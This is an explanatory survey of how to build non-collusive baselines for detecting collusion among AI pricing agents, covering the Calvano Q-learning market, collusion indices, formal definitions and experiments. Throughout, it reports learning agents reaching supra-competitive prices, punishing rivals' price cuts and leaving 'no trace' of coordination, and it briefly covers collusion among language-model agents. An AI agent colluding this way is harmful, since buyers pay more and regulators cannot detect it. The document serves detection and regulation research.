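# Estimating what AI agents would have done without coordinating, as a baseline for detecting collusion

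## What is a non-collusive baseline, and why does detecting collusion need one?

Collusion is coordination among sellers, or among bidders, that enriches them at the expense of the people they trade with. Its usual symptom is a price higher than competition would have produced. To show that sellers colluded, an investigator therefore normally compares what they did with a non-collusive baseline, which is an estimate of what they would have done without coordinating. Economists first built such baselines for firms where people set the prices. Many firms now let learning agents set their prices. These are programs that adjust their choices based on the results of earlier ones, and in simulations they have arrived at high prices without being instructed to and without exchanging messages.

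### The standard laboratory case

Much of the research uses a simulated market from *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020). In it, two copies of a simple learning program each set the price of one of two competing products, round after round, until their behaviour stops changing.

Demand in this market follows a logit formula. Each product has a weight, e^((a − p)/μ), where p is its price, a = 2 is its quality, and μ = 0.25 measures how different buyers consider the two products. Buying nothing has a weight of e^(a₀/μ), which equals 1 because a₀ = 0. A firm's sales equal its product's weight divided by the sum of all three weights. Each unit costs 1 to make.

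These numbers are enough to calculate two prices before any program runs. The static Nash price, at which neither firm can gain in a single round by changing only its own price, is about 1.473. The joint-monopoly price, which a single owner of both products would choose, is about 1.925. If s is each firm's sales, the static Nash price solves p = 1 + μ/(1 − s). *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) derives the condition for the monopoly price with the same parameters, p = 1 + μ/(1 − 2s). The monopoly price is higher because a single owner keeps the customers who switch to the other product when one price rises, whereas a lone firm would lose them to its rival.

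The learning program is Q-learning, a method from 1989 that improves by trial and error. It maintains a table with a row for every situation, defined here as the pair of prices from the previous round, and a column for every price. With 15 permitted prices, from 1.43 to 1.97, the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the current profit plus discounted future profits from charging that price in that situation. After each round the program updates one cell by averaging the old estimate with a new one, which is the profit just earned plus the discounted value of the highest estimate in the situation that followed. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but it sometimes charges a random price, less and less often as time passes. The table contains no description of demand, costs or the rival's program. Under certain conditions, Q-learning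 provably finds the best policy in an environment that doesn't change. A rival that is also learning changes the environment, so Calvano and colleagues had to check afterwards whether the programs had settled and how well they were playing.

### One round and many rounds

Suppose both firms charge 1.70. If they compete for only one round, either firm can raise its profit from 0.304 to 0.321 by cutting its price to about 1.57, which lowers its rival's profit to about 0.235. The rival cannot retaliate because there is no next round. Undercutting is profitable at any common price above 1.473, which is why theory predicts that firms in a one-round game will charge 1.473.

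When firms set prices repeatedly, a price cut today can lead the rival to charge less tomorrow. Under the simplest rule of this kind, which economists call a grim trigger, the rival charges 1.473 forever after any cut. A firm that undercuts a price of 1.70 then gains 0.017 once and loses 0.081 in every later round. Undercutting is profitable only if the firm values next round's profit at less than about 17 percent of this round's. Calvano and colleagues set that figure, the discount factor, at 95 percent.

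A price of 1.70 can thus be an equilibrium of the repeated game, meaning that neither firm gains by changing its strategy. Charging 1.473 in every round is also an equilibrium, and many other prices can be too. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) explains the general result, called the folk theorem, that sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes. Because the theory of repeated games does not supply a single competitive price, researchers mostly use the one-round game for their baseline. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) defines competitiveness by the one-round equilibrium.

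### The collusion index

With a baseline and a monopoly benchmark in hand, an experimenter can place any outcome on a common scale. The collusion index used by Calvano and colleagues is

Δ = (observed profit − baseline profit) ÷ (joint-monopoly profit − baseline profit)

so that Δ is 0 at the baseline and 1 at monopoly. For two firms that both charge 1.70, it is (0.304 − 0.223) ÷ (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.71.

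| Price charged by both firms | Sales per firm | Profit per firm | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.473 (static Nash) | 0.471 | 0.223 | 0 |
| 1.70 | 0.435 | 0.304 | 0.71 |
| 1.925 (joint monopoly) | 0.365 | 0.337 | 1 |

A price of 1.70 is halfway between the static Nash and monopoly prices, but it yields 71 percent of the extra profit, because profit rises steeply just above the Nash price and flattens near the monopoly price. *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs* (Eschenbaum and Meylahn, 2026) also notes this curvature. It makes scores harder to compare across papers, because some papers put prices into the formula where the 2020 study put profits. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) does this, and the same two firms would score 0.50 on its version of the index.

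### What the 2020 study found

Calvano and colleagues varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented, and ran 1,000 sessions for each combination. Average Δ ranged from 0.70 to 0.90. Prices almost always ended above the static Nash price and rarely reached the monopoly price. At the midpoint of the settings, a session took 850,000 rounds on average to settle.

Calvano and colleagues ran a forced-deviation test to find out what held the prices up. Once a pair of programs had settled, they made one cut its price for a single round, to the level that would earn it most in that round, and then let both follow their learned strategies. The other program cut its price in response, and both prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the deviating program's discounted profit in more than 95 percent of cases, typically by 3 to 4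 percent. When the forced cut was small, both programs set even lower prices in the following round. Calvano and colleagues argued that a system drifting mechanically back to its resting point would be unlikely to do that, and they interpreted the whole pattern as punishment.

They also ran programs for which collusion should have been impossible or pointless. Programs with no memory of past prices cannot punish anyone, and punishment has little effect on programs that heavily discount the future. Without memory, Δ was only slightly above what the coarse price grid alone could produce. With a discount factor of 0.35, Δ fell to 0.16.

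The price grid can move Δ away from zero without any coordination, even when the experimenter has written every equation. The exact static Nash price was not among the 15 permitted prices. Two programs that charged the nearest permitted price below it would score about −0.02, and two that charged the nearest one above it would score about 0.12. The distortion was larger early in training, when programs often charged random prices to experiment. The average random price is above the static Nash price, so Δ started out high even without collusion. For that phase, Calvano and colleagues replaced the zero baseline with the profit of programs that experiment just as often but charge the static Nash price the rest of the time.

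Two later studies also found high prices, but weaker evidence that the programs had learned to deter undercutting. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, Frick (2026) trained more modern algorithms in the same kind of market. Some reached collusive prices within about 50,000 rounds, but learned punishments made one-round price cuts unprofitable in only 36 percent of simulations. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs and reproduced the drop and recovery in prices after a forced cut. When they instead forced one program to raise its price, the rival's price dropped in much the same way in 960 of the pairs. Since the rival responded similarly to a raise and a cut, its response is weak evidence of a rule for deterring undercutting.

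### High prices, coordination and unlawful agreement

Discussions of algorithmic collusion often conflate the claims that prices are high, that the agents coordinate, and that an unlawful agreement exists. These claims require different evidence and depend on a baseline to different degrees.

Calling prices high means comparing them with a baseline, and cost alone is not a suitable one. In the 2020 market, the static Nash price, which is the equilibrium price for a single round, is already 47 percent above cost because the products differ and each firm has some power over buyers who prefer its own. The static Nash price equals cost only when firms with equal costs sell identical products. Economists call a price above the competitive level supra-competitive, a term that is meaningful only when the baseline is specified.

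High prices can have causes other than collusion. Calvano and colleagues write that supra-competitive prices are "not, per se, genuine proof of collusion", which for economists also requires a scheme of reward and punishment that keeps firms from undercutting each other. They cite a 2008 simulation by Ludo Waltman and Uzay Kaymak in which programs with no memory and no regard for the future held back output, and so raised prices, even more than programs that could punish each other. The programs without memory had no means of colluding and may have just learned badly. Programs that learn well can also produce high prices without threats. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes a proof by Natalie Collina, Eshwar Arunachaleswaran and three other computer scientists that a seller who picks prices at random with fixed probabilities, and never reacts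 to its rival, can lead a well-behaved learning algorithm to set high prices. Neither side then gains by changing its algorithm.

A forced-deviation test examines how agents respond to a price cut, so a tester can run it without a benchmark price but still needs a baseline to interpret the result. Two programs whose prices dipped after a disturbance and then returned to 1.473 would show the same pattern without harming anyone, so the tester has to know whether the price they return to is high. The 2020 study's argument that its programs punished price cuts also rested partly on a comparison with programs that had no memory and therefore could not coordinate.

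Lawyers and economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which firms agree on a price or an output, from tacit collusion, in which each firm chooses its own most profitable strategy, knowing that the others are doing the same, and prices still end up high. In a 1993 passage quoted by the law firm Winston & Strawn, the US Supreme Court described tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful". European law is similar in this respect. *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024) concludes that a collusive market outcome is generally legally neutral if nobody can identify any coordination behind it. The American Antitrust Institute (2025) reported no consensus on whether existing antitrust law can be applied to programs that learn to collude by themselves.

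An agreement can be proved without a baseline. American courts have long held that firms can fix a price by agreement even if they do not always stick to it. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) describes a suit over hotel prices in Atlantic City that a federal appeals court revived in July 2026. At that early stage, the court found it enough that the hotels allegedly fed current non-public prices and occupancy figures to a common platform, understood that their competitors were doing the same, and followed its recommendations at a very high rate. None of those allegations includes the but-for price, meaning what a room would otherwise have cost. That price matters when a court works out what buyers lost.

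Learning agents that exchange no messages may never produce evidence of an agreement. Calvano and colleagues remark that their programs "leave no trace whatever of concerted action". An investigator has only the prices and whatever access to the programs the law allows, so the case depends far more on the baseline than it would against a cartel with minutes and emails.

### Why the baseline is hard to know

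In a simulation, an experimenter can calculate the static Nash price from the demand formula and the costs, having chosen both. In empirical studies, costs and demand are typically unknown, as Bichler and colleagues note, and Eschenbaum and Meylahn expect that an auditor of pricing algorithms would likely have neither the competitive nor the monopoly benchmark. An authority that sees only past prices has no record of what each program would have charged in situations that never arose.

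More data of the same kind may not help. Econometricians call a quantity identified if unlimited data of the available kind would leave only one possible value for it. Suppose an observer knows the demand formula of the 2020 market exactly and sees both firms charge 1.70 and sell 0.435 units each, but cannot see their costs. If a unit costs 1, the firms are earning 71 percent of the possible gain from collusion. If a unit costs about 1.26, then 1.70 is the static Nash price and Δ is 0. Both costs fit the observations equally well, so a million more rounds at the same price would not show which is right. A larger sample can make an imprecise estimate more precise, but only a different kind of information, such as a reliable record of the firms' costs, would solve this problem.

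An investigator who knew costs and demand fully would still have to choose a baseline. They could calculate the static Nash price, which is what firms would charge in a single round if each were already playing its best reply to the others. But learning agents start out ignorant, experiment, and adapt to rivals that are also adapting, so they may charge a different price even without coordinating. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2026) calls Nash equilibrium the usual gold standard for competitive outcomes but argues against using it as the baseline because of what it assumes about agents' information.

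## What would it mean for learning agents to act without coordinating?

To estimate what learning agents would have done without coordinating, an investigator has to decide what to change about them. This is easier with a cartel, because the meetings and phone calls are separate from pricing, and one can imagine the same managers setting prices without them. A Q-learning program has no such separate part, because it uses the same table of estimates to punish a rival's price cut and to choose a profitable price. Researchers have used or proposed at least six baselines, and each changes something different.

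| Non-collusive baseline | What it removes | What it holds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Static Nash outcome | Future rounds, and the agents' ignorance of the market | Costs, demand and the set of firms |
| Equilibria that depend only on current conditions | Reactions to past conduct | Future rounds, stock levels and the timing of price changes |
| Learners without memory or sight of rivals' prices | Information about rivals | The learning rule and the market |
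| Agents with low regret | Any habit of passing up profitable price changes | The prices rivals actually charged |
| Agents trained separately | A shared training history | What each program has learned |
| Earlier human pricing | The software | The firms and, ideally, costs and demand |

### Removing the future, or only reactions to the past

The usual baseline is the static Nash outcome, which Hartline (2026), in *Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'*, defends as the settled meaning of competitive pricing in economics. If the one-round game has several equilibria, a researcher still has to choose among them. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) count every price up to the highest equilibrium price as competitive. An equilibrium can also be hard to calculate. In *Learning Collusion in Episodic, Inventory-Constrained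 Markets*, Friedrich, Pásztor and Ramponi (2025) found no formula for the equilibrium when sellers have limited stock, and had to compute it numerically.

A more basic problem is that this baseline removes learning along with coordination. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) partly addresses this by proving that "mean-based" algorithms settle at or right next to the static Nash price in several standard pricing games with identical firms. These algorithms almost never choose a price whose average past profit is clearly below another's. Other kinds of learners may not settle there. *Reinforcement Learning and Collusion* finds that when firms repeatedly choose quantities, programs that observe the previous period's price can learn the one-round equilibrium, but programs with certain richer kinds of memory never do.

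A less drastic baseline still lets agents consider the future, but they can react only to conditions that affect profits now, such as remaining stock or a price that a rival cannot yet change. In the market of Calvano and colleagues, only the programs' memory carries over between rounds, so this baseline is again 1.473 in every round. The two baselines differ when firms don't set prices simultaneously. If one firm sets its price first in each round and the other sees it before replying, the most profitable opening price is about 1.64 and the best reply is about 1.54. This gives an average Δ of about 0.37, even though neither firm uses memory or punishment. *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response* (2022) makes the corresponding policy argument that a single firm with a superior algorithm can raise prices without any collusion.

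When firms take turns setting prices, prices may never settle. In a 1988 model by Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole, two firms undercut each other until little profit is left, then one raises its price sharply and the cycle restarts. An investigator who compared two months of this cycle could find a large price increase that involved no coordination. But the model also has equilibria in which both firms hold a steady high price because each expects the other to match a cut. A baseline taken from this model can therefore include the same high price that the investigator suspects is collusive.

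### Removing information, or missed profits

Denying an agent information about its rivals seems closest to the ordinary idea of acting independently. Calvano and colleagues used programs without memory as a check, and *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (2026) studies sellers that learn without modelling their competitors' prices. An agent that cannot see a rival's price cut cannot punish it, but its choices can still become correlated with the rival's. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues describe earlier work in which two identical programs, neither of which ever randomises, try the same prices at the same time, so neither observes what it would gain by undercutting the other.

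*The Illusion of Collusion* (2024) therefore aims to remove the correlation. It proves that in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players do better if both cooperate but each gains by defecting, agents whose choices are entirely uncorrelated in the long run never come to prefer cooperation. The experiments by Bichler and colleagues suggest that giving sellers different programs is a practical way to break the correlation. One family of simple learning programs reached high prices when every seller used the same version, but prices quickly fell to the static Nash level when sellers used different programs. Because the programs in that family had no memory, a baseline that removed memory would leave their prices unchanged, but one that mixed the software would lower them.

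Low regret is a standard for each agent's own conduct. An agent's regret is the profit it missed, judged afterwards against the prices its rivals actually charged. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* describes low regret as a lower bound on rationality, since an agent that always chose its best reply would also satisfy it. Whether low regret rules out collusion depends on the kind of regret. An agent has low best-in-hindsight regret if no fixed price would have earned it noticeably more. Nisan and Zerah (2026) prove in *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* that agents meeting only this condition can still collude. Low calibrated regret is stricter because it also rules out a gain from consistently replacing any one price with another. When both sellers in a standard duopoly have low calibrated regret, prices converge to the competitive level.

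*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) defends low calibrated regret as a standard of non-collusive pricing. It also considers agents that judge a price by how rivals would have reacted to it, and classifies some of the outcomes they reach as collusion. This baseline is demanding because it assumes that a manager takes a rival's prices as given, even though by most business standards it is sensible not to cut a price when the rival would obviously match the cut.

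An investigator also cannot always demand both low regret and no information exchange. *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* constructs games in which an agent with low calibrated regret plays against an agent from a broad class of learning algorithms. Neither player sends a message, but the history of play always contains information that lets at least one of them earn more than any fixed action would. The result does not hold in every market, as convergence results for standard pricing games show. But it does mean that an investigator cannot assume in general that competent learners acting independently pass no valuable information to each other.

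### Removing the shared history, or the software

Two programs trained against each other can adapt to each other's behavior, and training them separately prevents this. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (Eschenbaum, Mellgren and Zahn, 2022) found that collusive programs reverted to static Nash play outside their training environment. A program may also price badly against an unfamiliar rival, so the change in prices can reflect poor pricing as well as lost coordination.

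The last baseline is the prices people set before pricing software arrived. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Clark and Ershov, 2023) describes an empirical analysis of the effects of widespread adoption, for which pricing without the software is the natural comparison. An advantage of this baseline is that it uses prices people actually charged. But the managers may already have been colluding, which would make the baseline too high, and software can raise prices for reasons unrelated to rivals, such as responding faster to strong demand.

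The economist Joseph Harrington (2024) studies firms that buy pricing software from the same outside developer. He compares coordinated adoption of the software with independent adoption, and predicts that if firms coordinated, the average price among adopters will rise with the number of adopters. However, firms that adopt software independently may still end up colluding on price. Harrington (2018) analyses a case in which rival managers independently adopt learning programs, and the programs come to use collusive pricing rules.

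### The dispute over collusion without threats

Economists usually attribute prices above the competitive level either to threats between sellers or to a seller failing to maximise its profit. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues aim to show that neither is necessary. In their simplest market, two sellers with no costs offer identical products at prices up to 1, and buyers always choose the cheaper one. The static Nash price is close to zero and the monopoly price is 1. One seller, the learner, uses an algorithm with low calibrated regret. The other, the fixed seller, draws its price each round from a distribution that never changes.

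An example shows why prices rise. Suppose the fixed seller charges 1 in 37 percent of rounds and otherwise charges between 0.37 and 1, with probabilities chosen so that its price exceeds any level x in that range with probability 0.37/x. The learner sells only when it is cheaper, so any price x in that range earns it an average of x × 0.37/x = 0.37 per round. A slight adjustment to the probabilities makes a price just below 1 the best choice, and the learner settles there. It then sells in the 37 percent of rounds when the fixed seller charges 1, and the fixed seller sells in the others. Each earns about 0.37 per round, and buyers pay 0.74 on average, which Arunachaleswaran and colleagues also report from their numerical work.

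Neither seller has a reason to switch algorithms. The learner is already choosing its best reply, and the other seller has no strategy that does noticeably better than the best fixed distribution against an agent with low calibrated regret. The two algorithms are therefore an equilibrium of a game in which sellers choose algorithms instead of prices.

Hartline accepts the result but denies that it is collusion. An equilibrium of the repeated game that is not an equilibrium of the one-round game is non-competitive, with or without threats. But "collusion fundamentally requires both players to be complicit", and here only the fixed seller behaves non-competitively. The learner faces demand that never changes and learns the best price for it, which is the minimum expected of a good pricing algorithm. Hartline argues that any reasonable definition of collusion must leave each seller a reasonable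 way to avoid colluding, and the learner has no better way to behave.

The same arrangement in the 2020 market shows more clearly where the two sides differ. If the fixed seller always charges 1.64, the learner's best reply is 1.54, and the fixed seller earns 0.237 per round, compared with 0.223 at the static Nash price. If the learner's price stayed at 1.54, the fixed seller could earn 0.253 by cutting its price to 1.50, so by the standard of regret it is forgoing profit in every round. But the learner would then cut its price too, and if both kept choosing their best replies, they would end up at 1.473 and earn 0.223 each. The fixed seller is therefore not optimising if we hold the rival's price constant, but it is optimising well if we hold the rival's algorithm constant. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues have refuted the usual economic view only in the second sense, although that is the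 sense that matters to a firm choosing software.

Replacing one seller at a time tests Hartline's claim about complicity. Prices fall to the competitive level if a second learner with low calibrated regret replaces the fixed seller, but stay high if another competent learner replaces the original one. By contrast, when two sellers hold a price of 1.70 by threatening each other, replacing either one with a seller that maximises each round's profit ends the arrangement. This supports Hartline, but the result depends on the replacement. Prices would also fall if a seller that always charged 1.473 replaced the learner. Hartline can reasonably exclude that seller because it would earn more by charging 1.54, but excluding it requires deciding what a reasonable firm would have used.

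The argument also covers only the learner's pricing, so the firm that chose the learner could still have colluded. Two firms could agree in private that one will run a learner while the other posts high prices, and the record of prices would look exactly the same as without the agreement. Hartline concedes that regulators may similarly be unable to distinguish a seller that manipulates the market from one that naively fails to optimise. Researchers still disagree about what to call collusion. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) lists the result of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues among the equilibria that support collusion. A baseline comparison cannot resolve the disagreement, because both sides measure from the one-round equilibrium and would calculate the same Δ, about 0.37 in the 2020 market.

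### Blocking one function of the algorithm

Legal cases also require specifying a replacement. In *Algorithms and Antitrust*, Inderst and Thomas (2025) argue that a counterfactual assessment is key to any case, whether under the general prohibition of cartels or under newer German and Italian provisions that can cover algorithmic collusion outside that prohibition. In their framework, the assessment depends on the type of algorithm and on how blocking certain of its functions would affect consumers. This is more precise than asking what would have happened "without the algorithm", but an investigator must choose which functions to block.

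In the 2020 program, the obvious functions to block are its record of the rival's last price and the weight it places on future profits. Blocking the first shrinks its table from 225 rows to 15, one for each price the program itself could have charged in the previous round. Calvano and colleagues found that reducing the second to 0.35 lowered Δ to 0.16. But both functions have legitimate uses. A program that records its rival's price can undercut it, and one that gives weight to future profits will take a loss today to learn about demand. Blocking responsiveness can even raise prices. Two learners with low calibrated regret settle at 1.473 in this market, but if one firm switches to a program that always posts 1.64, both prices rise.

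A firm also might not have run the same program with one part missing. It might have bought different software, gone back to pricing by hand, or adopted a rule of matching the cheapest competitor. Its engineers might also have found a way around the restriction. A program that had the demand formula of the 2020 market could calculate its rival's price exactly from its own price and sales, so hiding the rival's price would achieve nothing. An estimate of the non-collusive baseline therefore includes a guess, based on what the law would have allowed, about which software the firm would have chosen.

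A commentary by David Fisher for the American Antitrust Institute suggests that courts ask a more general question, whether the conduct interfered with each firm's pursuit of its own independent self-interest. This avoids listing functions, but it helps little with the fixed seller and the learner, because both charge high prices as a result of pursuing their own interests.

### Formal definitions

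*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) observes that collusion has no universal definition. One of the more general attempts comes from Foxabbott, Deverett and colleagues (2023), in *Defining and Mitigating Collusion in Multi-Agent Systems*, and applies to any game in which agents act repeatedly with partial information. Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, restate it as follows. Let C be a set of at least two colluders and V a non-empty set of victims, with no agent in both. Let π and π′ be two joint policies, each of which specifies how every agent behaves, and let Uⁱ be agent i's expected payoff. Then π′ is weakly collusive relative to π if and only if

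Uʲ(π′) > Uʲ(π) for every j in C, and Uⁱ(π′) < Uⁱ(π) for every i in V.

It is strongly collusive relative to π if, in addition, both π and π′ are Nash equilibria of the game.

This definition takes the baseline π as an input but does not specify how to choose it. If buyers count as a player in the 2020 market and both firms charge 1.70, the outcome is weakly collusive relative to 1.473, because both firms earn more and buyers are worse off, but it is not collusive at all relative to the monopoly price of 1.925. The definition also does not require complicity. The fixed seller and the learner both earn more than at the static Nash price, at buyers' expense, so they are weakly collusive under this definition despite Hartline's objection.

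*Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) gives a more specific definition of collusion, which requires that the third party's welfare fall below its level at the static Nash outcome and that the agents' strategies include a punishment for each agent that deviates. The fixed seller does not punish deviations, so the same prices are not collusive under this definition.

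Some agents are supposed to coordinate, and for them a baseline without coordination would be useless. *Colosseum* (2026) studies language-model agents that share a task and can exchange messages. It measures collusion by how far a subgroup's behaviour falls short of the joint objective the designer gave the agents.

Rose and colleagues also study language-model agents, and object that the definition by Foxabbott and colleagues assumes known, coherent payoffs that such agents may not have. They propose instead that a group colludes when its members communicate, take harmful actions, and would not have taken those actions without the communication. They count observing another agent's past actions as communication, so any two sellers that can see each other's prices would satisfy the first condition. They must therefore rely mainly on the causal condition to separate collusion from ordinary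 competition, but they drop it from the version they use because testing it requires counterfactual simulations that an investigator cannot always run.

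## What prices do independently trained agents reach in experiments?

An investigator who had the sellers' programs could try to produce the non-collusive baseline by rerunning the programs in a model of the market, blocking any means of coordination, and recording the prices. The simplest way to block coordination is to hide each seller's prices from the other. In several experiments, prices stayed high anyway because the programs drew wrong conclusions from their own sales records.

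### Sellers that ignore each other's prices

In *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, Yuhang Wu and Assaf Zeevi simulate two sellers with no costs. A seller that charges p while its rival charges q sells 2.5 − p + 0.4q units, plus mean-zero random noise. The static Nash price is 1.5625, and the joint-monopoly price, which Wu and Zeevi call collusive, is about 2.083.

Neither seller knows the demand formula. Each fits a straight line to its own past prices and sales, ignoring the rival's price. It then calculates the price that would maximise revenue if the line were correct, and adds a small random amount so that it keeps learning. Wu and Zeevi show three runs of 10,000 rounds with identical settings, in which the random amounts shrink over time. One run ended near the Nash price, one near the collusive price, and one in between.

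The cause is an ordinary statistical error. A seller that raises its price by 1 loses one unit of sales if its rival's price stays the same. But suppose that in the seller's records, the rival's price tended to be r higher whenever the seller's own price was 1 higher. The rival's higher price adds 0.4r units to the seller's sales, so recorded sales fall by only 1 − 0.4r. Customers seem less sensitive to price than they are, and the seller charges too much. If both sellers have the same r and the same average price, they settle at a price of 2.5 ÷ (1.6 − 0.4r).

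| r in both sellers' records | Apparent loss of sales when price rises by 1 | Price where both settle |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.4 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5625 (static Nash) |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.79 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.083 (collusive) |

When r is 1, each seller has only seen what happens when both prices rise together. Each therefore estimates the effect of raising both prices, as a joint monopolist would, and both arrive at the monopolist's price without having responded to each other. Wu and Zeevi prove that average prices settle when the random amounts fade gradually, but demand does not determine r, so the sellers could settle at any of a continuum of prices.

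Persistent exploration removes the error. If the random amounts never shrink, they eventually account for most of the variation in the records. The two sellers draw them independently, so r tends towards 0 and both prices tend towards 1.5625. Wu and Zeevi prove this when exploration is strong enough relative to the bias from ignoring rivals. Their condition seems stricter than necessary, because prices also converged in 18 simulated markets that missed it by a factor of ten or more. They conclude that high prices among sellers of this kind are better understood as "failures to learn" than as collusion.

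In the two-seller example, though, exploring forever through random price changes with a variance of 0.05 would cost each seller 0.05 in profit per round. The gap between Nash and collusive profit is only 0.163, so the collusion index would be about −0.31 with prices centred on the Nash price. Using an index of 0 as the baseline would then overstate what these independent learners earn.

Sellers that include the rival's price in their demand estimates reach the Nash price without this expense. Hiding rivals' prices to prevent coordination can therefore raise prices above what better-informed sellers would charge independently. *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion* (Possnig, 2026) derives conditions under which algorithms in a repeated pricing game learn an equilibrium, and also finds that the outcome depends on the combination of what they observe and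 market conditions.

### Identical programs that choose in step

Wu and Zeevi's sellers explored at random, but programs that don't randomise can have perfectly correlated records. *The Illusion of Collusion*, by Connor Douglas, Foster Provost and Arun Sundararajan, studies this in a game with only a high and a low price. If both sellers choose high, each earns β, and if both choose low, each earns γ. If they differ, the low-priced seller earns 1 and the other earns nothing, with 1 > β > γ > 0. Each program records only its own choices and earnings, and has no information about the other seller, including whether one exists.

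Suppose each agent earns β = 0.7 when both choose the high price and γ = 0.3 when both choose the low price. Two copies of a deterministic program that start with empty records make the same choice in every round. Each copy therefore records 0.7 for the high price and 0.3 for the low price, never the payoff of 1 from undercutting, and settles on high. Against a rival that picked either price with equal probability, the high price would average 0.35 and the low price 0.65, so the program would settle on low.

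Douglas and colleagues prove that identical deterministic programs always end up preferring the high price. They also prove that a broad class of randomised programs never does so in the long run. Programs in this class must keep some minimum probability of choosing each price, and their probabilities must eventually settle. The second condition matters because a designer could write randomised programs that learn to collude while their probabilities keep changing.

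Many practical programs are in between, because they randomise at first and stop later. If both sellers choose at random for one round and then commit to whichever price did better, they both commit to the high price a quarter of the time. That probability shrinks exponentially as the random phase gets longer. But if the randomness fades gradually, more exploration can bring the programs closer to colluding, because each program learns that the low price earns little from early rounds in which both charge it. By a rough approximation, programs whose randomness fades slowly are likely to end at the high price when γ is less than a quarter of β.

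Deterministic programs reach high prices less often, but still reach them, when their settings or start times differ. Douglas and colleagues tested a deterministic method, upper confidence bound (UCB), which adds a bonus to the average payoff of any price it has seldom tried. They gave the two sellers bonuses of different sizes in 73,000 trials with varying payoffs, and 41.3 percent ended with both sellers preferring the high price. When one seller started up to 99 rounds before the other, 37.7 percent of 71,000 trials ended that way. Slight changes in the settings could reverse the outcome.

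Replacing the algorithm seems to prevent high prices better than adjusting it, because the high prices set by UCB algorithms largely disappeared when Bichler and colleagues gave sellers different software. Their experiments ran for 250,000 rounds in five markets with 21 possible prices. UCB's high prices also varied widely from run to run, and the effect was much weaker with more than three sellers. The contrast with the 41.3 percent may partly reflect the games, since a seller with 21 prices has more ways to find a profitable price cut.

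Douglas and colleagues also checked their results in a market with 100 prices from 0 to 10 and a Nash price of 3. Programs that randomised at a constant rate priced near 3. UCB programs reached the maximum price of 10 when demand had no noise, but scattered across lower prices when it did. Real demand is noisy, so the exact lockstep in the theorem is probably rare outside simulations.

For Q-learning, too, many of the high prices come from experiments that give every seller the same settings. *Beyond Human Intervention* (Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz, 2025) found that when settings differ between agents, it is difficult for all of them to earn supra-competitive profits. Agents that also learned to model their rivals could restore such outcomes. *Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compared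 table-based Q-learning with two methods that use neural networks. The neural networks generally priced closer to the Nash level, and pairing two different kinds reduced high prices further. However, *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) concludes that asymmetric pricing technology can increase collusion, so an investigator can't assume that giving sellers different software produces a competitive baseline.

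### Prices the programs did not try

A standard Q-learning program updates only its estimate for the price it charged. In the 2020 market, when both programs charge 1.70, one can raise its short-run profit by cutting its price to about 1.57. But a program that last charged 1.57 when its rival charged much less will have a low estimate for that price. If it has since stopped experimenting, it will never correct the estimate. A price of 1.70 can therefore persist simply because neither program has learned that undercutting is profitable.

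John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2024) compared this method with one in which the program also learns from prices it did not charge, by working out what each would have earned against the rival's actual price. Bichler and colleagues report that the choice of method affected the outcome in a market where all buyers go to the cheapest seller. Deng and colleagues report that the second method may lead to more competitive prices. To learn this way, a program needs some model of demand and usually the rival's price. It could use the same information to detect and punish a price cut, so a rerun that withholds the information to prevent punishment also prevents this kind of learning.

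Too little exploration has the same effect as learning only from prices charged. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin (2023) simulated an electricity market in which Q-learning programs reached seemingly collusive outcomes. With Nikolay Tchakarov (2024), they argued that insufficient exploration was a key driver of the results of Calvano and colleagues. Bichler and colleagues reported that their Q-learning programs did not collude when the programs explored enough. Lambin (2024) obtained high prices even from Q-learning programs without memory and attributed them to the sellers experimenting at the same time. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza described a related effect, "spontaneous coupling", in which the learning process links the behaviour of programs that do not condition on their opponent's prices.

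Given these results, an investigator can lower simulated prices by increasing exploration until the programs stop missing profitable price cuts. But this changes the programs' competence as well as any coordination between them, and an independent firm might not explore that much. Douglas and colleagues point out that a firm facing stable demand would do better with a program that experiments less and less over time, because constant experimentation keeps losing money. Wu and Zeevi, by contrast, argue that when sellers ignore rivals' prices, each has a reason to explore more than the other, because the one that explores more estimates demand more accurately. The right exploration rate for the baseline therefore depends on which situation the firms were in.

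### Rematching

Another way to rerun the agents is rematching, in which an experimenter pairs a trained agent with a partner it did not train with, leaving its learned behaviour unchanged. If high prices depend on conventions that two agents developed together, those prices should disappear after rematching.

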